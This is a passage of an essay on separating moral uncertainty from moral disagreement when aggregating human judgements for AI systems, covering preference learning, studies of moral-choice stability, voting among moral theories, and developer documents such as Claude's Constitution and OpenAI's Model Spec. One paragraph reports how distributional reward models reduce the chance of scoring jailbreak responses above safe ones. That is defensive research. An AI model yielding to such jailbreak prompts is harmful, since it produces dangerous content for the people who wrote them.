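Suppose three senior nurses are choosing the hospice's rule. Two have credence 0.9 in view 1 and the third has credence 0.1. If they average their credences and then score the options, A gets 6.3, B 7.6 and C 3.7, so they adopt B, the compromise. If each nurse instead scores the options using her own credence and votes for the best one, A wins by two votes to one. The two nurses with credence 0.9 score A at 9, B at 7.9 and C at 1, so they vote for A. The third scores A at 1, B at 7.1 and C at 9, so she votes for C.

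The vote does not show how little the majority would lose by accepting B instead of A. Each of the two nurses would lose 1.1 points by her own estimate, while their colleague would gain 6.1. The nurses could keep this information without averaging their credences, because averaging their final scores for each option also gives 6.3, 7.6 and 3.7. They lose it when each turns her scores into a choice. Ranking the options would not preserve it either, since A also wins the Borda count, by 4 points to 3 for B and 2 for C.

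Which order is better depends on the nurses' role. If they have the authority to decide, each can ask the group to count her considered choice, and the one who is outvoted has lost fairly. If the director only wants their advice about which view is correct, she should combine their credences, though a plain average may be the wrong method. If the nurses all started undecided and each formed her opinion from separate evidence, the 0.1 cancels one of the 0.9s, which leaves a credence of 0.9 and makes A best again. The average makes more sense if the nurses have all considered the same arguments and only weigh them differently.

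Now suppose all hundred staff have credence 0.6 in view 1. Each of them would choose B, so a vote on the rules would be unanimous. But if the trustees ask only which view is correct, everyone will truthfully answer "view 1". A system that treats these answers as certain will give view 1 a weight of 1, score the options at 10, 8 and 0, and recommend A, which nobody on the staff wants. The trustees could avoid this by asking how confident people are, or by asking about the rules themselves.

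### Asking the same person twice

A split result can also mislead the trustees. If sixty of the staff are certain of view 1 and forty are certain of view 2, they will answer the trustees' question 60 to 40. But the expected totals are the same if all hundred have credence 0.6 in view 1 and each reports whichever view seems more convincing at that moment, saying "view 1" with probability 0.6. The trustees therefore cannot tell from the totals alone whether the staff disagree with each other or are each uncertain.

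The trustees can find out whether the staff are certain or undecided by asking them again a week later. If the staff are certain, they will all repeat their answers. If they are undecided, each will give the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so about 48 of them will switch, even though the totals stay close to 60 and 40. For cases in between, the trustees can compare how often different people disagree with how often the same person changes their answer. Different people will disagree about 48% of the time in both groups, while the same person will never change their answer if the staff are certain and will change it 48% of the time if they are undecided.

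Asking people the same question more than once can miss their doubt. People with credence 0.6 in a view who always report the view they find more likely will give the same answer every time, just as people who are certain would. So a repeated answer doesn't establish conviction, although a changed one is a sign of doubt, or at least of inattention.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with sixty pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in shuffled order. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

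When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals also gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. Just 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

On the most evenly divided pair, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other. Random answers could have produced those totals. But participants gave their usual answer to this pair 86.4% of the time on average. The published figures imply that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for two answers from different people. The split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people, though individuals also changed their answers a good deal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this much inconsistency makes it hard to be confident that the patient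 with 52.9% is really the group's choice.

They also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people did so for 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. The comparison probably understates the gap, because each session's model was based on about sixty answers, while the models for comparing people used answers from all of their sessions. Even for an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly, agreement between sessions was only 88.6%.

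The participants do not seem to have been careless. On the evenly divided pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers most often when their other answers suggested that they ranked the two patients almost equally. Some may have been indifferent between those patients, in which case alternating was consistent with a settled view.

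### What a changed answer means

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight facts about each patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The people who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed, so these rates could be too low for the general public.

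Some participants relied more and more on the facts they considered most important, while others kept changing how much each fact mattered to them from one session to the next. AI models trained on a person's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones, depending on the type of model. For the least stable group, models trained on an early session also tended to get worse at predicting later sessions.

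A developer who wants to follow these people's values has to decide which of their answers to follow. Keswani and colleagues explain why the developer cannot decide this from the choices alone. Someone who starts to ignore most of the facts may be tired, in which case her early answers are the better guide, or she may have worked out what she cares about, in which case her later ones are. The hospice's trustees have the same problem if a nurse switches to view 2 between two questionnaires. They should follow her new answer if she has heard a good argument, and perhaps neither answer if she has just finished a night shift.

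Interviews can help because they record people's reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds, while explaining their decisions, about whether a fact about a patient was relevant. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. A survey that stopped at the first answer would have recorded an opinion that this person revised after a little more thought.

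### Letting people say they can't decide

Most surveys of this kind force people to choose, which can change which option wins. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Sixteen people have to choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. When the same people can also answer "undecided", X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and seven people are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

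They tested whether undecided people split evenly. One group of 62 people answered fifteen questions about kidney patients and could ask for a coin toss, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group asked for the coin about 30% of the time. In the group without a coin, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient. In the group with one, the figure was 89% ignoring the tosses and 77% counting each toss as half a vote for each patient, and both figures differed from 83% by a statistically significant amount. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these results imply that people who would have liked a coin toss chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. They had a leaning, and the forced choice turned it into a full vote, as the trustees' question did with the staff who were 60% sure.

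Forcing people to choose can make very small differences look decisive. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly chose the one who drank less. When they could toss a coin instead, most did. A developer who saw only the forced choices might conclude that one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

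People may ask for a coin for reasons other than a credence of 0.5. In a second experiment, with 132 people in each group, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for why people might be undecided: the patients seem nearly equal, both have strong claims, neither does, or each is better in some way. No explanation fitted all of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. Near equality was the best explanation for 29 of them and strong claims on both sides for 22. For another 30, a neural network that offered no explanation predicted best. Some people may also have wanted to avoid responsibility. At the hospice, a nurse could ask for a coin because she finds both views equally plausible, because she is sure that A and C are equally bad, or because she doesn't want to be the one who decides.

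Language models express much less of this indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to eight models from 2024 and 2025, sixty times each. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while no model did so in more than about 6%, and the models rarely chose a coin toss when they could. Further training on a small number of human decisions increased the indecision they expressed but did not fully reproduce the human pattern. It is not obvious that a model should reproduce it. The human figure comes from many people who each answered once, so a single model answering repeatedly could match it only by varying its answers to imitate disagreement between people.

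### Agreement with oneself and with others

Developers of AI systems often pay people, called annotators, to label text or compare a chatbot's responses. They usually check whether annotators agree with one another. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that developers should also check whether each annotator gives the same answer when asked again later. Their review of research on language processing found that few papers report doing so.

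Results differ among the papers that do report it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were. Their agreement was modest, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But each annotator's ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. This resembles the case of the sixty and the forty, in that people consistently apply different standards from one another.

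In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by contrast, participants sometimes changed their minds. They compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked a chatbot. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if people waver over close calls. The researchers therefore fitted their model only to the strong preferences. This makes the data more reliable but removes the cases in which people were in doubt, so a model trained on the rest has little chance to learn that people found any of the comparisons difficult.

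A statistical method in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates several sources of disagreement, including items that are hard for everyone and annotators' individual tendencies. In its case study, annotators had stable individual tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. Hard items were not the main source of disagreement. In such cases, averaging more answers will measure the mix of annotators more precisely without bringing anyone closer to a single correct label.

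People can also change in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Their judgements had converged, so not all the change between rounds was random error.

None of these labelling tasks was about ethics, but they show that neither explanation can be assumed. Anyone who collects judgements has to check.

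### What preference learning does with the answers

Preference learning usually skips this check. The developer pools people's choices without recording who made which, and fits one score *s* to each output. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, output *a* beats output *b* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*))).

This probability is one half when the two scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as *a*'s score rises further above the other. The formula allows for some randomness in people's choices but assumes that everyone is making noisy guesses about the same scores.

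Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when this assumption is false. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data. This can include the person's identity, their instructions, the day of the week, or a passing error of judgement. In their model, an output *a* has a value *u*(*a*, *z*) that depends on the hidden context *z*, and a person comparing two outputs picks the one with the higher value in that context. The developer sees only how often people choose each output over each other output, with all contexts combined.

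They prove that the learned scores then rank the outputs by Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an output wins, averaged over the other outputs. The theorem assumes that the data is unlimited, that every pair comes up equally often, and that scores can take any value.

The proof starts from the fact that if an output won more often than the model predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, in the simplest version, each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An output's predicted share of wins against a randomly chosen rival depends only on its own score and rises with it. One output therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it wins a larger share.

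In the hospice example, the sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and the forty prefer the reverse. A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 40%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A will beat B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong but their average is right. A system trained to maximize the learned score would recommend A, although B has the highest average on the staff's own scores.

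The theorem holds whether the context varies between people or within one person. Suppose all hundred staff have credence 0.6 in view 1 and answer each comparison according to whichever view seems more convincing at that moment. The data will look the same, so the system will learn the same scores and again recommend A. But this recommendation depends on how the staff handle their uncertainty. If they instead weigh both views before each answer, they will all prefer B to A and A to C, and the system will recommend B.

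### Stakes that the choices leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would prefer to see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who could not afford college without the grant.

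Suppose that the 80% of students who don't qualify lose 1 point from seeing the information and the 20% who do qualify gain 50. Showing it is worth 9.2 points on average, but if students know whether they qualify, it wins only 20% of comparisons. If instead every student thinks they have a 20% chance of qualifying, each would calculate the same 9.2 points and choose to see the information every time. The data then reflect the stakes, because people who are uncertain can take them into account before they answer. When each person knows their own situation, nobody does this calculation, and the data show only how many people prefer each option. The students are uncertain about a fact, but moral uncertainty works in the same way if people weigh it before answering.

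More data would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons like these can always recover the ranking by average value. In the hospice, if the forty scored option B at 1 instead of 7, they would still rank it between C and A, so every comparison would stay the same. But B's average would fall from 7.6 to 5.2, and A, at 6, would become the best option. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

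Preference learning recovers the right ranking in some cases. For example, it does so if the hidden context adds an independent random error to each output's value, and the errors all follow the same distribution, which must not be too unusual. Lapses of attention may come close to meeting these conditions, so a little carelessness need not distort the ranking much. The errors that come from moral views are not independent, because someone who holds view 1 rates A higher and C lower for the same reason.

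Ignoring the stakes can also be an advantage, because it prevents anyone from swinging the result with one enormous score, as the nurse did by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model gives each output a range of possible scores with a probability for each. In one version, every output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

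Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives one half when the means are equal. The developer adjusts the means and standard deviations until they make the observed choices as likely as possible. The other version divides the scale into a fixed set of scores and learns a probability for each. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, the spread need not shrink as the data grow, because it represents differences between contexts rather than a shortage of evidence.

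They tested the method on data from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful of two chatbot responses, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained a model without labels for which half each comparison came from. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the model attributed to the responses themselves rather than to hidden context. For the version with means and standard deviations, this was 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed two aims.

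The ranges can also help guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. With the combined data, ordinary preference learning scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks tested. This fell to 13% when the researchers used the version with fixed scores and judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

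A wide range shows that something is missing from the data, but not what. If the method recovered the hospice's scores correctly, A and C would each range from 0 to 10 and B only from 7 to 8. A cautious system would choose B, whether the staff were divided or undecided. This would be a sensible hedge if they were undecided, but if they were divided it would give the minority something close to a veto, since a view held by two people in a hundred could be enough to lower the bottom 1% of an option's range. The majority could reasonably object. To find out whether the staff are divided or undecided, a developer would have to record who gave each answer and ask some of the questions again.

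### From the theorem to real training data

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, traces the central equation, which predates chatbots, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that several people rediscovered it. The survey also gives a shorter proof of the theorem and describes how real training departs from its assumptions.

One departure is to take a majority vote on each pair before training the model and treat the minority's answers as noise, as many developers do. The model then learns the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. At the hospice, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so after the vote, the data from a staff split sixty to forty are identical to the data from a hundred people who are all certain of view 1. The developer has recorded the group's leaning as a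 conviction, which is the same mistake the trustees made.

The choice of outputs to compare also matters, because near-copies of an option can change the Borda winner, as the extra ways of convicting Smith changed it for Julia. If a chatbot adds a clumsily worded copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original, B wins 67% of its comparisons on average and overtakes A, which still wins 60%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so a learned ranking can depend on how many copies of each answer the model happened to produce.

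Comparisons also force people to pick one answer when they may find several acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) studied this problem in Malaysia, where people from different regions and communities can have good reasons for different answers. For instance, a chatbot asked when the country became independent could say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Twenty participants judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts on social and cultural questions. Three participants saw each prompt, and each of them marked three responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

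For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. A system that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other acceptable ones. The response labelled C was the single winner for only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it for 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons, some of which drew on local customs or practical concerns, are better evidence that they were not answering at random. But no one judged the same prompt twice, so the figures don't show how firmly anyone held their judgements. Accepting both 1957 and 1963 also doesn't necessarily mean that a person is unsure, because she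 may know exactly what happened in each year and think the question has two good answers.

The hospice's trustees could use this method and ask which rules each member of staff finds acceptable. If people accept any rule they score at 7 or more, all hundred will accept B, sixty will accept A and forty will accept C. This reveals a compromise that forced choices had hidden, and nobody has to compare one person's scores with another's. But the result depends on the threshold people use. If they accept only rules they score at 9 or more, nobody will accept B.

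## Giving an AI system one or the other

Suppose the hospice installs a chatbot to answer patients' questions at night, and a patient asks it how long she has to live. The company that built the chatbot has to decide in advance how much it should tell her. The company could give the chatbot several moral theories and a credence in each, or train it on the judgements of many people. Engineers have tried both designs, and hybrids in which the share of people who hold a theory serves as the credence in that theory.

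### Moral theories as voters

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) presented the first working version of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Its agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest possible reward. The agents have a fixed credence in each moral theory and a separate reward for each.

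The agents face small simulations of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit *X* people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley will hit one bystander instead. A utilitarian theory subtracts a point for each person harmed. A simple deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, subtracts points only for harm the agent causes, so using the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

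If the agent averages the scores, its choice can depend on the units chosen for each theory. If *X* is 5, the agent should use the switch once its credence in utilitarianism passes 0.2. If the designer writes the deontological penalty as −10 instead of −1, which is the same theory in different units, the threshold rises to 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for voting methods that would make a theory's influence depend only on its credence.

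They rejected lotteries in which the agent draws a theory at random, with chances equal to its credences, and does what that theory recommends. Such an agent could never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. It would also be dangerous if it drew a new theory at every step. Suppose a theory with credence 0.001 recommends shutting down the internet forever, which is appalling according to every other theory. After 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that the agent has shut it down.

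Next they tried what they call Nash voting, in which each theory gets a budget of votes for the whole task and learns to spend it to its own advantage. In the basic trolley task, both theories spend everything on the only decision, so the theory with more credence wins however many people are on the track. When the agent faces two trolleys in a row, the theories learn to save votes for the case where more is at stake. But another task showed that Nash voting also fails to compromise. In that task, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing.

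| | Push the man | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Using the switch is an obvious compromise if *X* is large. Agents that used Nash voting almost never chose it, because they took the best option under whichever theory had slightly more credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman had more success with a version of equal variance. The program calculates each theory's vote for an action as

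(*Q* − μ) / σ,

where *Q* is the total score the theory expects if the agent takes that action, μ is the theory's average over the available actions, and σ measures how widely its scores typically vary across the situations the agent meets. The program then weights the votes by credence and adds them. These agents used the switch when the two credences were fairly close, and did so more readily as *X* grew. They had the same weakness as Abdullah's grant decisions, though. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button that neither theory would ever press, agents that had been using the switch often did nothing instead.

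Another experiment showed a problem that arises only when a decision takes several steps. Before the agent can push the large man, it has to lie to a guard. Utilitarianism assigns no penalty to the lie, and the deontological theory assigns a small one. With a standard learning method, each theory's vote is calculated as if that theory will control every later step, which makes the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. The agent often lied, but the deontological theory then won the vote on pushing and the trolley hit the *X* people anyway, so the lie achieved nothing by either theory's standard. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing each theory's vote on a prediction of what the agent as a whole would do next.

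The programmer knows each theory's scores and can make its votes match them. But Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the credences could come from either the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, as if the choice made no difference. Survey respondents can exaggerate, and those who lose can complain.

The agents act on their designer's uncertainty but are not really uncertain themselves, since no argument against utilitarianism could change their credences. A designer can change the credences without retraining the agents, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained them with many different sets.

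### Several perspectives in one answer

With language models, designers no longer have to write a numerical reward for every theory by hand. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) describes two later designs. In one, by Dognin and colleagues, a system writes a short recommendation from each of several ethical perspectives and merges them into one response, using weights learned from similar situations. In the other, by Dubey and colleagues, a system scores every possible action from five moral perspectives, adds up the scores, and picks the action that best completes its task with the highest total.

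These systems resemble an uncertain agent, but Yaacov objects to treating moral diversity as uncertainty about which single theory is correct. Yaacov holds a form of value pluralism in which conflicting positions can all be morally acceptable in the same case, so the weights should reflect how much each consideration matters in that case. For example, a care robot is looking after Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is violently resisting treatment he needs. Sedating him would limit the harm, but restraining him would violate his autonomy and rough handling would destroy his trust. Yaacov thinks the robot should use light sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance together, a combination that no single perspective would recommend.

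Yaacov mainly criticizes the two designs for applying weights to a situation the system may have misunderstood. Careful discussion often uncovers facts that change what the choice is about, and weights learned in advance may then no longer fit. Also, the scores in Dubey and colleagues' design affect only how the system pursues a goal, not whether it should. If the task is to launch a weather balloon and launching from any available site would destroy a village's only source of clean water, the system should question the launch.

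Yaacov's alternative has two layers. A universal layer rules out morally indefensible positions, and a local layer can add a culture's or an institution's own priorities within those limits. This leaves room for both moral judgement and people's differences, but somebody has to decide where the universal layer ends. In the hospice, that decision would settle most of the argument, because the sixty may see option C as a wrong to the patient that no local custom can excuse, while the forty may see it as a custom the local layer is meant to allow.

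### A robot in a burning hospital

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use one number for both kinds of weight. They use a theory's credence as a proxy for the share of people who endorse it, and add in a footnote that it could also express one individual's confidence.

In their example, a small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that dozens of patients may need if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.6, favours saving the insulin. A deontological rule, with credence 0.4, requires the robot to go where someone is in immediate danger.

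The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast that the blockade will last is unreliable, while applying the rule requires no forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when the robot evaluates the left room, then rescale the two credences to sum to 1. This lowers the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. For the right room, it stays at 0.6 because the robot can easily predict that going there will save one person.

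They score the left room at 1 under utilitarianism and the right room at 3 under the rule, with zeros elsewhere, so the robot rescues the patient. It would have done so without any adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment matters in a second version of the case, where the rival theory is a kind of utilitarianism under which the robot follows a rule if there is one and calculates otherwise. A rule about saving lives covers the right room, but the robot has to calculate for the left one.

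| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism with rules | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted score | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. This violates the Pareto principle, and Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can do the same. They argue that this is a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses in the total, rather than a defect. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but men had the higher rate overall because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

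The comparison is a poor defence. At Berkeley, the departmental figures are the better guide to whether the departments treated women unfairly. The equivalent figures here are the two theories' own rankings, and both put the left room first. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If we subtract 4 from both of the second theory's scores, that theory still scores the left room one point higher, but the left room wins overall, 0.6 to −0.87. An ordinary average doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same credences for every option.

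The adjustment makes no sense on either reading of the weights. If they are credences, a slow processor is no evidence that utilitarianism is false, and nobody can be 60% confident in a theory when considering one door and 13% confident when considering the other. If they are shares of the population, people don't stop being utilitarians because a robot has little time to decide. Instead, the forecast deserves less confidence. Utilitarians would want the robot to allow for that by giving the insulin a lower score, since it will save fewer people if the blockade is likely to end soon.

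Szabo and Modgil do identify a real problem with surveys. People who favour utilitarianism when they know the outcomes may prefer simple rules for a robot that has to guess them. But the solution is to include that uncertainty in the survey questions.

The robot needs weights for moral disagreement and probabilities for the blockade. It acts for a whole community in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone, so the people who may depend on it should have a say in its priorities beforehand. Its designers' moral credences could help them decide what to propose, but they are a poor substitute for the community's agreement.

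### Starting from people

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose openly how to combine people's judgements. Preference learning already combines them, roughly by Borda count when the data have hidden context, but usually nobody has decided that it should. They expect a more deliberate approach to be fairer, because it would consider more people, and to give more accurate answers, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something. They also expect it to win wider acceptance.

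These benefits can call for different weights, since fairness favours equal votes while accuracy favours giving more weight to reliable and independent judges. Conitzer and colleagues notice this tension when they discuss anonymity, and they leave open whether experienced evaluators should count for more. That should depend on the question being decided. Pharmacists should count for more than patients if the hospice's chatbot has to say whether a drug is safe to take with morphine, but their expertise gives them no such advantage on whether it should volunteer a prognosis.

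One of their proposals is to have a jury rank several possible answers to each question. The developer would then combine the rankings by an explicit rule and train the system on the result. Another is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and then use it to simulate the vote of a representative population, perhaps every time someone asks the system a question. Simulation is cheap and could include kinds of people whom surveys often miss. But a simulation of the hospice staff's votes, though it may be good evidence of what a nurse would choose, gives her no chance to object to the prediction or to change her mind after hearing a colleague's argument.

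Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people. They have in mind systems like constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles. In the original version, the program repeatedly picks a principle and prompts the model to revise its latest answer accordingly. If each entry on the list is equally likely to be picked, writing the same principle twice in slightly different words doubles its influence, although nobody has become more confident in it.

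In a fuller version of the idea, people would rank answers and explain their rankings using a fixed menu of principles. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, and then learn how to combine the ratings. People would have a say in how much each principle counts, but the system would judge each particular answer by the principles. This division is sensible as long as designers remember which stage they are working on, since they have a reason to treat people equally but none to give principles such as honesty and politeness equal weight.

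A developer who has chosen a fair rule may still not get a system that follows it. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways training can distort the result. A model scores every possible answer using a limited number of adjustable parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that, for a simple kind of model, this can leave one answer with a lower score than another even though everyone who compared the two preferred the first. Such a system can act against a unanimous preference, as the firefighting robot can, but without even a theoretical reason for doing so.

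The survey also covers methods that don't use a single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a system to give answers that do as well as possible head-to-head against any alternative. If one answer beats all the others, the system always gives it, so at the hospice it would choose A. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses at random among several answers. If a hundred people were divided in the same way as Jason's credences about whom to hire, the system would choose A 20% of the time, and B and C 40% of the time each. Members of a divided group might value having those chances, but Jason, who is only unsure, would gain nothing from them.

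Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction when the data are anonymous comparisons. If people's choices closely follow how much they value each answer, ordinary preference learning can do about twice as badly or worse. With only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of people the population contains, and therefore to apply almost any standard of fairness.

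In a much older proposal, from 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He used "muddle" for contradictions within one person's wishes, "spread" for unpredictability in what that person would come to want, and "coherence" for strong agreement among many people whose own wishes were neither muddled nor spread. Designers could use these terms to distinguish a hundred people who are each torn from a hundred who firmly disagree with one another, though both groups lack coherence. Nobody has worked out how to build such a system.

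### What developers write down

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. It mentions the two problems together in its aim for Claude to act with wisdom and skill "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

Anthropic handles uncertainty by not committing Claude to one ethical theory. As quoted in the blog post *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, it wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", that is, confidence in each position that matches the strength of the case for it. Another blog post, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the closest thing to a policy on disagreement, which is Anthropic's hope that many people from different ethical traditions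 would recognize Claude as sensible, open-minded and culturally savvy.

Conduct that every tradition finds sensible would be both a hedge and a compromise, as option B is at the hospice. But hedging and compromise can require different conduct. Suppose Claude found a decisive argument for view 1. Calibrated uncertainty would then favour telling patients everything, but Claude would still have a reason to choose B if it hoped to seem sensible to families who hold view 2. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed decision procedures, so it relies on Claude to recognize that hedging and compromise are different reasons.

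In one respect, Anthropic clearly uses human authority as a response to uncertainty. It asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values, even when Claude is confident that it is right. It does so because training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Claude's overseers therefore have power over it because they can correct errors, not because each of them is entitled to a vote. A reliable way to check an AI system's values would weaken this argument for oversight, but not the public's claim to a say.

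The legal publication Lawfare notes that many ethical traditions put family or community before individual autonomy, and that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral between traditions. This is close to the dispute between views 1 and 2. A family that holds view 2 could believe that Claude is sincerely uncertain and still object that people like them had no say in how it would treat them. Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Experts can improve a company's credences, but they don't represent anyone. Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which members of the public helped choose the principles, came closer to representation.

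OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and default standards of honesty and style. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the 2025 version as a chain of command with five levels. A chain of command deals with disagreement by settling whose instructions take priority. It can do this even when nobody is morally uncertain, and it does not indicate which instruction is ethically correct.

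OpenAI also presents the Model Spec as something the public can influence. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company made the 2025 revision partly in response to outside feedback. Feedback can show a company that it has overlooked an argument, or that a rule offends people it had not thought about. But unless the company commits in advance to a way of counting responses, the public is advising it and not sharing in the decision.

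### Does a vote avoid the moral question?

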